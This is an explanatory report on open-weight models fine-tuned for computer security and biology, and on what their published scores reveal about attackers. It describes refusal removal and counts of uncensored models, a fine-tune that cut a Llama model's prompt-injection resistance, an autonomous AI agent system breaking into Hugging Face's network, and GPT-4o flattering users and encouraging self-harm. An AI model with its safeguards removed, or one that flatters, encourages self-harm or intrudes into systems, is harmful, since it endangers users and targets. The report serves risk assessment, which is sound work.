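# Publicly released security and biology versions of open models as evidence of what attackers can build

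## What a specialized derivative is and what it might reveal about attackers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on computers the developer controls, and outsiders can only send them requests.

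A specialized derivative is made by taking an open-weight model, called the base model, and training it further for one field. People regularly publish such derivatives. Companies, researchers and hobbyists have made them for computer security and biology, mostly with defensive or scientific aims. An attacker can download the same base model and run the same kind of training secretly. The published derivatives therefore provide a sample of how much a team can add to a model it did not build, which is otherwise hard to see.

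Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found it flattering users and encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which cannot be withdrawn. Developers also cannot rely on the filters that companies use to catch harmful requests to closed models, because someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave the filters out, and the developer cannot see how the model is used.

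### Three ways of training a derivative

Builders use three main methods, alone or in sequence. Continued pretraining is further training on raw text from the field, and it mostly changes what the model knows. Supervised fine-tuning is training on example prompts with the desired answers or actions; it changes how the model responds to requests of that kind. In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success, which changes how reliably it carries a task through. (*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, also has labels for compressing a model and for merging several into one. These give people new models to download without new lessons in any field.)

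Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) sorts eleven security models by these stages. Four had only supervised fine-tuning, and two, SecGPT-2.0 and Alibaba's XekRung-8B, went through all three stages. XekRung-8B averages 81.04% over fifteen security benchmarks, compared with 72.01% for its base model, Qwen3-8B.

Those two averages do not show which stage of training produced the gain. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) give a better idea in *MiST*, because they also tested their models partway through training. They trained two Qwen models on security documents that another model had rewritten in several forms, a variant of continued pretraining that they call mid-training. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference tuning, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The smaller model averaged 62.4 before preference tuning and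 61.7 after it, against 48.6 for Qwen3-8B. The preference tuning used general examples, not security ones, so it is no surprise that the score changed little. They also compared the rewritten documents with a raw-text corpus about twice the size, and the rewritten documents produced the better model on nearly every test, so the amount of training text is a poor guide to how well a derivative performs.

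Reinforcement learning can raise security scores substantially, sometimes even when developers aren't aiming at security. KrASIA, a business news outlet, reported that GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 54.4% on the security benchmark ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for its predecessor GLM-5.2, which has the same underlying base. Z.ai credits longer and more varied reinforcement learning in software environments, and says it did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model. The benefit of specialist training therefore depends on how much general training would have improved the same model over the same period.

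The size of a derivative's measured gain depends on which model is treated as its base. A raw pretrained model only continues text and has not yet learned to follow instructions, so almost any chat training is likely to raise its score. Ovadia and colleagues started their 8-billion-parameter model from a raw checkpoint but compared it with the finished version, Qwen3-8B, which is a more demanding comparison. For the 32-billion-parameter model, no raw checkpoint was public, and they started from the finished one. Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning from its own Foundation-Sec-8B, which it had made from Llama-3.1-8B, so either earlier model could be treated as the base.

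### More skill or fewer refusals

A derivative may outscore its base model because it has more knowledge or skill, or only because it has stopped refusing requests. This second change, called refusal removal, need not add any skill.

In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the released model scored 0 on one set of long-form biology questions. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it refused to answer, so the score is no evidence of what the model knows. They also made a version that refused almost nothing, and it performed about as well as before on GPQA, a written test of graduate-level science. If a hobbyist had published such a version as a biology model, its jump from 0 would have looked like a major gain in biology knowledge.

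Developers may label a model "Cyber" because it is more permissive or because it is more capable, so the name alone does not show which applies. OpenAI describes the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a closed model for defenders, as trained mainly to be more permissive, and does not expect it to beat plain GPT-5.5 on every security test. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that early testers found 3.5 Flash Cyber significantly more capable than the ordinary 3.5 Flash.

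The two effects can also occur together unintentionally. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a related case in which a Llama model's resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an adversary hides in the model's input) fell from 0.95 to 0.15 after fine-tuning on about 55,000 synthetic security examples.

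Attackers can easily obtain a model that is willing to answer harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that builders have already tuned the safeguards out of thousands of open-weight text models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this themselves, but raises concerns about highly motivated users who have both. A derivative that only refuses less is therefore weak evidence that attackers can do something new. An increase in the model's skill is more informative, and measuring it requires a base score from a version of the base model that answers the questions.

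### Written tests and hands-on tests

Written tests consist of questions with known answers, often multiple choice. Hands-on tests put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with tools and a task to complete. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, makes a similar distinction between knowledge tests and agent tasks that add interaction and execution. Ovadia and colleagues used written tests, and they claim only better security knowledge, not readiness for live operations.

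A model can know a lot about security and still do poorly at hands-on work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 920 real flaws, all since repaired, in 139 open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and must find a flaw, demonstrate it with an input that crashes the program, and write a repair that leaves the rest of the program working. In an early round on 615 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a valid repair 82.3% of the time when it was given the crashing input and the crash log. When it had to find the flaw itself, in projects with a median length of about 613,000 lines, it succeeded 19.2% of the time.

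A language model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so a score on hands-on tasks measures the model and harness together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the full tasks in the harness Claude Code and 5.4% in another harness, OpenHands, under the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the gap to OpenHands loading whole files into the model's limited working memory, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. An agent can also take only the actions that its harness provides, as *Cochise* (2026) notes about its own harness for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

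Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. If they are right, this is a serious problem for anyone who compares models. On the programming test SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. They do not extend the claim to models of very unequal ability, so a harness is unlikely to explain the whole gap between a small security derivative and a frontier model. It could more easily account for a derivative's gain over its base model. XekRung and MiST gained about nine to thirteen points on written tests, and on a hands-on test a change of harness could produce a gain of that size without any training.

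Running both models in one harness removes most of the problem, but not all of it, because a derivative may be strong in the harness it was trained in and mediocre in another. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of sixteen test environments in which models fine-tuned on records of agents at work did much worse after small changes to the interface.

Larger budgets also let models solve more tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after testers raised the allowance from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 scored 19.2% with the $10 cap and 34.1% without it. Elicitation is evaluators' term for this kind of effort to get the most out of a model, whether through prompting, tools or training. An attacker with a valuable target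 may spend more on elicitation than a benchmark author does.

### Three comparisons and two formulas

A derivative's score means little unless it is compared with other models' scores. Comparing it with the base model's score shows what the further training added. Comparing it with the frontier baseline, the score of the strongest model available at the time on the same test, shows whether the addition matters much. A security derivative that beats its base but trails a general-purpose model offers little to an attacker who can use the general-purpose model. Government evaluators make similar comparisons for open-weight models. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's security capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Comparing the derivative with a model that evaluators deliberately tuned for harm, as OpenAI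 did with gpt-oss, shows whether public builders have come near what a determined, well-equipped team can achieve.

Call the derivative's score D, the base model's score B and the frontier baseline F, all on the same test under the same conditions. Then:

$$\text{gain over base} = D - B$$

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{D - B}{F - B}$$

In a hypothetical case where the base model (B) scores 40, the derivative (D) 50 and the frontier model (F) 80, the derivative has closed 10 points of a 40-point gap, or a quarter. If a new frontier model then scores 90, the gap from the base model grows to 50 points, and the same derivative has closed only a fifth of it.

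The share of the gap closed can mislead if F is poorly chosen. Ovadia and colleagues include GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which averages 61.2 on their tests. With that score as F, the gap is 12.6 points, and their 8-billion-parameter model gained 13.1, closing 104% of it. Overtaking GPT-5.4-mini is a respectable result for a model of that size, but it isn't evidence that the model has reached the frontier. The share is also unreliable when F is barely above B, because a point or two of noise can then change it greatly.

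Scores from different collections of tests are not comparable, either. Qwen3-8B averages 72.01 on the fifteen benchmarks in the *XekRung Technical Report* and 48.6 on the MiST collection, a difference of more than 23 points for the same base model. Subtracting one team's B from another team's D would therefore give a meaningless result.

### A natural experiment, in the loose sense

Few builders of these specialized models set out to study what attackers could do. They had products to sell, networks to defend or papers to write. Their releases resemble what public health researchers call a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an event or process outside a researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. One of its examples is the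 minimum price for alcohol that the Scottish government introduced in 2018. Researchers had no part in the policy, but they could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths in Scotland with those in England, which had no minimum price. With AI models, the exposure is specialist training, and the unmodified base model serves as the comparison group, as England did.

Treating derivatives as natural experiments is attractive because they show what people did with the money, data and skill they had, whereas researchers in a laboratory study have to guess at all three. But nobody controlled who built what. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that some writers reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases in which exposure was as good as random. Derivatives would fall far short of that requirement, because builders pick the base model and the training, and often the tests they report. The review *Natural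 Experiments* describes the equivalent problem in public health as selective exposure, in which the people an intervention reaches differ from others in ways that affect the outcome.

Builders also choose what to publish. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that Cisco's Antares models learn to search a codebase for vulnerabilities and to change direction when a lead fails, and that the company would vet who could download them. Cisco restricted access to its most capable version, which has three billion parameters, because of how it might be misused. A survey of public downloads would miss that model and any that attackers built and kept private, so it remains an open question whether public models show the least or the most that attackers can build.

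The most plentiful evidence of what attackers can build is the released security models and their scores on written and hands-on tests. Some of the same tests have been run on newer general-purpose models, and the results show how long a specialized model's lead lasts. Some biology derivatives are language models tuned on medical or biological text, and others are versions of sequence models, which learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Incident reports record which models criminals and state hackers have used in the cases that were detected. Models that evaluators tune for harm come closest to a true experiment, because the evaluators choose the training and can test the model before and after it.

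## Which security and biology models people have released

Most people who publish a derivative do so on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download models. Outsiders can count these models and read their model cards, the descriptions that builders write for their own uploads. The counts are the same kind of evidence as the cards, because they rely on names, tags and descriptions that the builders chose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found that a derivative's card tends to be shorter than its parent model's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

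### Counts of models with refusals removed

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. These tags indicate that someone has removed the model's refusals. Two censuses with broader searches found more. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (upload pages that usually hold one model each) by September 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 12,360 for January 2024 to early March 2026.

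The three totals measure different things, so the lower figure for July 2026 is not evidence that such models are becoming rarer. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and cards for a list of words that included "roleplay". 10a Labs collected 17,727 candidates and had GPT-5 sort them, without checking the results against human judgement. It found that producers released about 89 new uncensored models per month before an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. 10a Labs also notes that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 such models by starting from a small dataset and using deep learning to find more.

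In the 10a Labs count, 8,164 repositories, or about two thirds, held compressed copies of uncensored models. These copies need less memory, so they run more easily on ordinary computers. Only 3,471 repositories held original uncensored models, and the rest held merged models and training datasets.

In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 models modified to remove refusals complied with an average of 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. But none of the counts of modified models gives the number of security or biology derivatives, because the searches used words about refusals, not words about a field. Every count would miss a biology model whose builder had left the refusals alone, and could include a role-play model with no specialist training.

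In a second search, 10a Labs looked through the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model, including 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. It describes these as conventional applications built on existing models, and says the applications' developers added the malicious part through prompts and connected tools, without further training. People who want an AI hacking tool therefore often settle for a general model that doesn't refuse.

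### From WhiteRabbitNeo to Deep Hat

WhiteRabbitNeo is one of the older families of security models built on open models, and its makers have changed base models several times. Migel Tissera introduced the first version in December 2023. According to its card, WhiteRabbitNeo 13B is for offensive and defensive security, and was released to preview its capabilities and "to assess the societal impact of such an AI". Tissera later said in the announcement *Kindo, the pioneering AI Access Security Broker (AIASB), has acquired WhiteRabbitNeo* that someone needed to build an AI for offensive security and that it was best to do so in public.

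Kindo, which sells software for managing AI in large companies, bought WhiteRabbitNeo in July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Kindo raises $20.6M to secure enterprise AI management* (2024). Tissera stayed on to train the models and advise. In SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, Kindo vice president Andy Manoske says the model has to be uncensored to help security teams, and acknowledges that adversaries can use it equally well to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. He likens it to Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits that both penetration testers and criminals use. He also says the model is meant to write exploit code that security software can easily recognize.

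| Date | Version | Parameters | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | WhiteRabbitNeo v1 | 13 billion | Llama 2, judging by the licence |
| By February 2024 | WhiteRabbitNeo 33B | 33 billion | a DeepSeek model, judging by the licence |
| August 2024 | WhiteRabbitNeo 2 | 8 billion and 70 billion | Llama 3.1 |
| October 2024 | WhiteRabbitNeo 2.5 | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
| May 2025 | WhiteRabbitNeo V3, open version | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
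| July 2025 | Deep Hat V3 32B | 32 billion | not named |
| Undated | Deep Hat v2 | 30 billion | not named |

The 2024 dates are the last-update dates shown in the WhiteRabbitNeo account's list of models, so the models may have been released somewhat earlier. The DeepSeek licence appears on the page for WhiteRabbitNeo 33B v1.

When Kindo (2025) launched V3, it reported that the model family had been downloaded more than 140,000 times. It also reported that the open version solved 5% of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, while the best frontier model solved 22.5%. Kindo did not publish a score for the base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with these figures, so how much the open version improved on it is unknown.

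Two months later Kindo (2025) renamed the family Deep Hat and announced the 32-billion-parameter version. The downloadable model DeepHat V1 is probably V3 renamed. A copy of the V3 model card that the user Hadisur uploaded as *WhiteRabbitNeo-V3-7B* lists 7.61 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the base. *DeepHat V1 7B* (2025), a page from the model-hosting company Featherless, lists the same size and base for DeepHat V1. It gives a publication date in April 2025, before Kindo had announced either V3 or the new name.

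The larger versions are harder to find. Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* describes the current model as proprietary with open-source roots, and as a mixture of experts, meaning that only part of the network processes each piece of text. DeepHat lists only one public model on Hugging Face, which has 7 billion parameters. A survey of downloads would therefore include Kindo's small model from 2025 but miss the two larger ones, as well as the Antares version that Cisco restricted.

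Kindo says it continually evaluates base models to find the best ones for coding. An attacker with a private collection of training examples could do the same and train each better base model on that collection, which would improve the attacker's model even if the examples were no better.

### Who builds security models and how much effort they spend

The people and groups releasing these models range from students to security companies. Antoni Błoch, a cybersecurity student in Kraków, made *Qwen3-1.7b_for_cybersec*, a very small model for testing the defences of AI systems, and describes it as partially uncensored. *pentest-llm* is a personal research initiative, according to its model card. RedTeamLab's *Qwen3.6-27B-redteam-v5* belongs to a series that also includes a defensive model. The developer oyildirim released *CyberStrike-OffSec-35B* for penetration testers and security researchers.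 VEXT Labs, a company that builds automated security testing, trained *VEXT Pentest-7B* partly on anonymized records of its own agents probing systems with permission.

| Builder or model | Base model | Training examples | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Błoch | Qwen3-1.7B | 64 | not stated |
| *pentest-llm* | Qwen3-8B | 2,804 | under 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card |
| RedTeamLab | Qwen3.6-27B | 3,760 | 40 minutes on one A100, a data-centre chip, for about $8 |
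| oyildirim | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 115,250 pairs of better and worse answers, plus supervised examples | H200, a newer data-centre chip; time not stated |
| VEXT Labs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | more than 260,000 | eight A100s for about 22 hours |

VEXT Labs used about 4,000 times as many examples as Błoch and roughly 260 times as much chip time as RedTeamLab, but its whole run took only about 176 chip-hours, which a small company can easily rent. Computing is no barrier to this kind of training, though good data may be, since few people have records of real penetration tests. The $8 covers only one training run. It excludes the work of collecting examples, any failed attempts, and the base model, which Alibaba had already paid for.

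The model cards don't show whether the expensive models are better than the cheap ones. Błoch and RedTeamLab report no benchmark scores. RedTeamLab gives its final training loss, which measures how closely the model fits its training examples, but a low loss on 3,760 records is weak evidence of how well the model would handle unfamiliar targets.

Every base model in the table is a Qwen model. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't establish Qwen's share of security derivatives, but the censuses of uncensored models also show heavy use of Qwen. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share of the main uncensored families rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. 10a Labs found that models of Chinese origin, mostly Qwen, rose from 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since. It attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability,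 not to a preference for Chinese models. Size probably matters too, since 41% of the uploads it counted have 3 to 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

Some developers care more about removing a model's refusals than about improving its skills. QuaduxIT, a German firm that makes software for engineering offices and accounting, released *Qwen3.8-27B-Whitehat*. The firm wanted help with security work that hosted models refuse, and did not want to send details of its vulnerabilities to an outside service. In the firm's own test, the model complied with all ten offensive security requests, while the base model complied with none. It still refused all 18 requests involving physical harm or child abuse. QuaduxIT says the training changed the model's behaviour but not its knowledge, and reports that spot checks showed no change in general ability. If so, the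 release gives attackers nothing beyond what Qwen3.8-27B could already do without its refusals.

Larger firms have also complained about hosted models. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its network. According to Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, without success. Boudier, who posts on the company's blog, argues from this that defenders should have an open model running on their own machines before they need it. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep building and publishing these models, whatever attackers do with them.

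### Checking the builders' claims

The card for *pentest-llm* reports 100% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with approximately 25% for its base model, Qwen3-8B. Many cards don't include a comparison with the base model. However, no whole number of successes out of ten gives 25%, so the author must have estimated the figure or given partial credit. More than half the training examples came from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary system commands, and the author calls the test a "GTFOBins benchmark" in the card's summary. Several of the tasks amount to looking up an entry in that catalogue.

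At least one test task seems to have been in the training data. The card describes all ten tasks as "held-out" from training, but its sample training record has the same problem and answer as the first test task. The base model's score may also understate its knowledge. According to the author's notes, it often explained the theory when the test required a command. Training on 2,804 short examples could easily teach a model to reply with a command, which might account for most of the reported gain. The small number of tasks is a lesser problem, although ten successes out of ten would also be consistent with a true success rate of about 70%.

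CyberStrike's tests are much larger. On SecEval, a written test of 2,189 questions, oyildirim reports 81.39% and calls the model number one, ahead of GPT-4-turbo at 79.07%. The other two models in that ranking are GPT-3.5-turbo and Yi-6B. All three competitors are years old. oyildirim started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is much newer and might have beaten GPT-4-turbo before any security training. The card gives no security score for this base model, so these figures don't show what the training added.

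On another written test, CyberMetric, oyildirim mistakenly ranks CyberStrike fourth with 86.61%, above two models with 87.00%. It should be sixth among the models shown.

Unlike the other two model cards, VEXT Labs' card gives its base model's score on a recognized test, CyberMetric. It reports 74.1% for Pentest-7B, 52.7% for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 71.3% for GPT-4o. But oyildirim's table gives GPT-4o 88.89% on a version of the same test, more than 17 points higher. The two builders may have used different questions or prompts. If the higher figure is right, GPT-4o clearly outperforms Pentest-7B instead of trailing it. VEXT Labs also calls Pentest-7B the first open-source security AI model, but the first WhiteRabbitNeo came out more than two years before Pentest-7B's 2026 card.

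A model with a careless model card may still be capable, and an attacker choosing a tool might try several. The cards do show that many people can carry out the training and end up with a working model. Better tests are needed to measure how much skill the training adds, preferably run by someone other than the builder.

### What Hugging Face bans and removes

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed doesn't necessarily fall under that rule, because its builder may not have designed it for attacks. Whether the rule applies depends largely on what the builder says about the model.

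In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber" ("abliterated" is a common term for a model with its refusals removed). Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which required users to accept conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another open-weight model. Other uploaders openly marketed models on the site for attacks, including another version of GLM-5.3 described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The removal therefore did little to stop attackers from getting an uncensored GLM-5.3. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

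10a Labs thinks that taking down originals generally achieves little, because other users repackage each one an average of 2.4 times. The number of copies varies widely, though. Copies of one producer's 192 models make up about 1,800 of the 8,164 copies, and the average for everyone else's models is about 1.9. Some obscure models probably have no copies, so removing those would work. Removing a popular model would leave copies under other accounts and on other services such as Ollama, from which users can install a model with a single command.

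Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs suggests that acting against a few such accounts would have more effect than pursuing hundreds of producers. One of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 uploads. Even if such action succeeded, it would mostly hinder people who cannot modify a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards on their own, but that offering the results to everyone goes further.

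### Private models, duplicates and downloads

The censuses miss private models and mostly cover one site. 10a Labs did not search ModelScope or Gitee, two Chinese platforms, or cover direct downloads. An attacker who had built an unusually capable model would have little reason to upload it anywhere, so the missing models may well include the most capable ones.

Counts also include multiple copies of the same model. Kindo's small model, for example, has been republished as Hadisur's copy of V3 and as *DeepHat V1 7B GGUF*, a compressed version by the user 3Simplex. 3Simplex says that downloading and converting the model took ten minutes. Featherless' *DeepHat V1 7B Dup* describes another upload, evidently a duplicate. Counting all of these as separate security models would greatly overstate how many teams had done any training.

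Download figures don't show how many people use a model, because Hugging Face does not publish the number of separate users. One person may download the same model each time they start a new cloud machine, while a thousand customers of a hosting service can share a single download. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the uncensored models, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. The figure was unavailable for 837 of the repositories, and according to VEXT Labs' model card, nobody tracks downloads of Pentest-7B.

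Low download counts are no more reliable than high ones. CyberStrike's main page showed 61 downloads in a month, and Błoch's model had two. But CyberStrike's compressed versions, which most people with ordinary computers would choose, are in a separate repository and counted separately. One capable user is also enough to do harm with a model, and the public radio station WYSU (2026) points out that developers have no way to monitor that person.

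## Scores on written security tests

Several companies and universities have compared their security models with the base models on established written tests, which makes these models easier to judge than most hobbyists' releases. Trend Micro built Llama-Primus from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), and Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct from the same model (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). Four others started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, namely MiST, XekRung, IBM's CyberPal 2.0 (*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) and the university-built *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026).

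| Model | Security training | Tests | Base average | Derivative average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Primus-Base | continued pretraining | 6 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 3.1 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning | 6 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 1.2 |
| CyberPal 2.0 8B | supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 65.9 | 80.4 | 14.4 |
| RedSage-8B-Ins | continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 5.6 |
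| MiST-8B | mid-training on rewritten text, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning | 13 | 48.6 | 61.7 | 13.1 |
| XekRung-8B | continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 15 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 9.0 |

The averages for the first two models are simple means of the published scores. Each team chose its own tests, so the gains can't be used to rank the models. CyberPal 2.0 also comes in three other sizes, with gains of 7.5 to 12.2 points.

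### The 15.88% gain of Llama-Primus

Yu and colleagues report that continued pretraining improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's aggregate score by 15.88%. This is the relative rise in the sum of seven scores, from 2.29 to 2.66. Mayoral-Vilches mistakenly repeats it as a gain of 15.88 percentage points.

Six of the seven scores run from 0 to 1. The seventh is the average error in predicting a vulnerability's severity on a ten-point scale, and the team subtracts it from the sum of the other six. This error fell from 1.27 to 1.09, which accounts for about half of the improvement. Without the severity test, the sum rises by only 5.2%. Gains on the accuracy tests ranged from 0.4 to 8.7 points.

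A later version, Llama-Primus-Reasoning, scored 7.1 points (10%) higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from study material for CISSP, a professional security certification. However, Llama-Primus-Reasoning reasoned before answering and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. When both models reasoned first, the difference fell to 4.9 points.

Weerawardhena and colleagues report a largest relative gain of 24%, or 13.4 points, on a test of classifying vulnerabilities. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct beat Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on two of the six security tests and did slightly worse on the other four.

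### How much the base model contributes

Suryanto and colleagues tested old and new base models alongside the specialists built on them, so their results can roughly separate the effect of a newer base model from the effect of specialist training. They gave raw models five solved examples before each question and gave finished models none. On multiple-choice questions, the software took the option with the highest probability under the raw model, so a raw model could not lose marks there for answering in the wrong form. Finished models had to write an answer that the software could recognize.

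| Model | Specialist security training | Raw version, five examples | Finished version, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 75.44 | 68.52 |
| Llama-Primus-Base | yes | not tested | 71.69 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | yes | 76.90 | 75.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 80.81 | 75.71 |
| RedSage-8B | yes | 84.56 | 81.30 |

The raw Qwen3-8B model scored 9.12 points higher than Llama-Primus-Base, but it had five examples to work from. Without examples, its lead was 4.02 points. With examples, it led Foundation-Sec-8B by 3.91 points. The finished versions of Qwen3-8B and Foundation-Sec-8B scored almost the same.

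Moving from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3 added 5.37 points with examples and 7.19 without. Security training on Qwen3 added another 3.75 and 5.59 points, respectively. The newer base model therefore raised scores more than the security training did in both conditions, though RedSage, which had both, beat every other model of its size. About 80% of the 3.75 points came from two of the nine tests: vulnerability classification and one part of a benchmark for industrial control systems.

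The older specialists do better on MiST's tests. Ovadia and colleagues report averages of 53.5 for Foundation-Sec-8B, 50.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Primus and 48.6 for Qwen3-8B. Foundation-Sec's lead comes from threat-intelligence tasks such as identifying attack techniques, where it scores 37.3 and Qwen3-8B scores 9.4. In the *XekRung Technical Report*, however, Qwen3-8B is ahead of the reasoning versions of both older specialists, by 3.5 and 9.1 points. So a newer base model often matches an older specialist, but not on every kind of task.

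Alibaba also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and slightly larger model. It scored 77.29 without specialist security training, 5.28 points above Qwen3-8B. XekRung's three stages of training had added 9.03 points. An attacker who just waited for the next Qwen model would have got more than half of that improvement.

Lily-Cybersecurity-7B is an older specialist model, fine-tuned from Mistral-7B on 22,000 conversations about security. It averaged 55.74 in RedSage's tests, almost 13 points below the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no specialist training. Neither Suryanto and colleagues nor Ovadia and colleagues tested Mistral-7B itself, so the effect of Lily's fine-tuning on its scores is unknown.

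### Gains that come from a weak baseline

Fine-tuning can raise a score without adding knowledge if the base model was losing marks for the form of its answers, as the base model in the *pentest-llm* test apparently was.

This probably explains most of the accuracy gain in Huang (2025), *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge*. Huang trained Llama 3 on 80% of the 10,000 questions in CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, and tested it on the other 20%. The best training method raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.84. Random guessing among the four options would score 0.25. The prompt asked for the answer in one exact format.

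Yet the *XekRung Technical Report* lists a score of 80.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 10,000-question test without any tuning. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are different models, but they are closely related, so such a large difference in knowledge seems unlikely. More likely, Huang's untuned model often failed to reply in the required form. If it could already answer about 80% of the questions, the training added roughly 4 points, some of which may come from familiarity with the style of the questions. Full fine-tuning, one of Huang's three methods, reached only 0.76, below the untuned Llama 3.1.

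Scores for one model vary even more on SecEval. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Suryanto and colleagues report 35.4%, Alibaba reports 38.6%, Yu and colleagues report 49.7% and Weerawardhena and colleagues report 85.5%. The model is the same each time, so the 50-point spread must come from the prompts, the scoring or the choice of questions.

The test set-up can change which model scores higher. In RedSage's tests, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scores 30 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SecEval, which accounts for nearly half of its average gain. In Cisco's own tests, it scores 2 points lower than the Llama model on SecEval.

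XekRung's gain has a similar weakness. Alibaba reports a score of 37.64% for Qwen3-8B on the multiple-choice part of CTIBench, a threat-intelligence benchmark, while the MiST, RedSage and CyberPal teams report between 58% and 63% for the same model. A baseline in that range would reduce XekRung's average gain from 9.0 points to about 7.5.

The remaining gain is also narrow. Four CTIBench tasks account for 82% of the reported improvement, and Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train the model on three of these types of task. XekRung gained an average of 2.2 points on the other eleven tests. Training on these types of task is legitimate, but it makes the overall average overstate how much the model learned about security in general.

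Levi and colleagues compared CyberPal with versions of Qwen with reasoning enabled, so their baselines are stronger. But four of their nine tests come from the team's earlier work, which also supplied the original training data. The 8-billion-parameter model gained an average of 19.4 points on those four tests and 10.5 on the other five.

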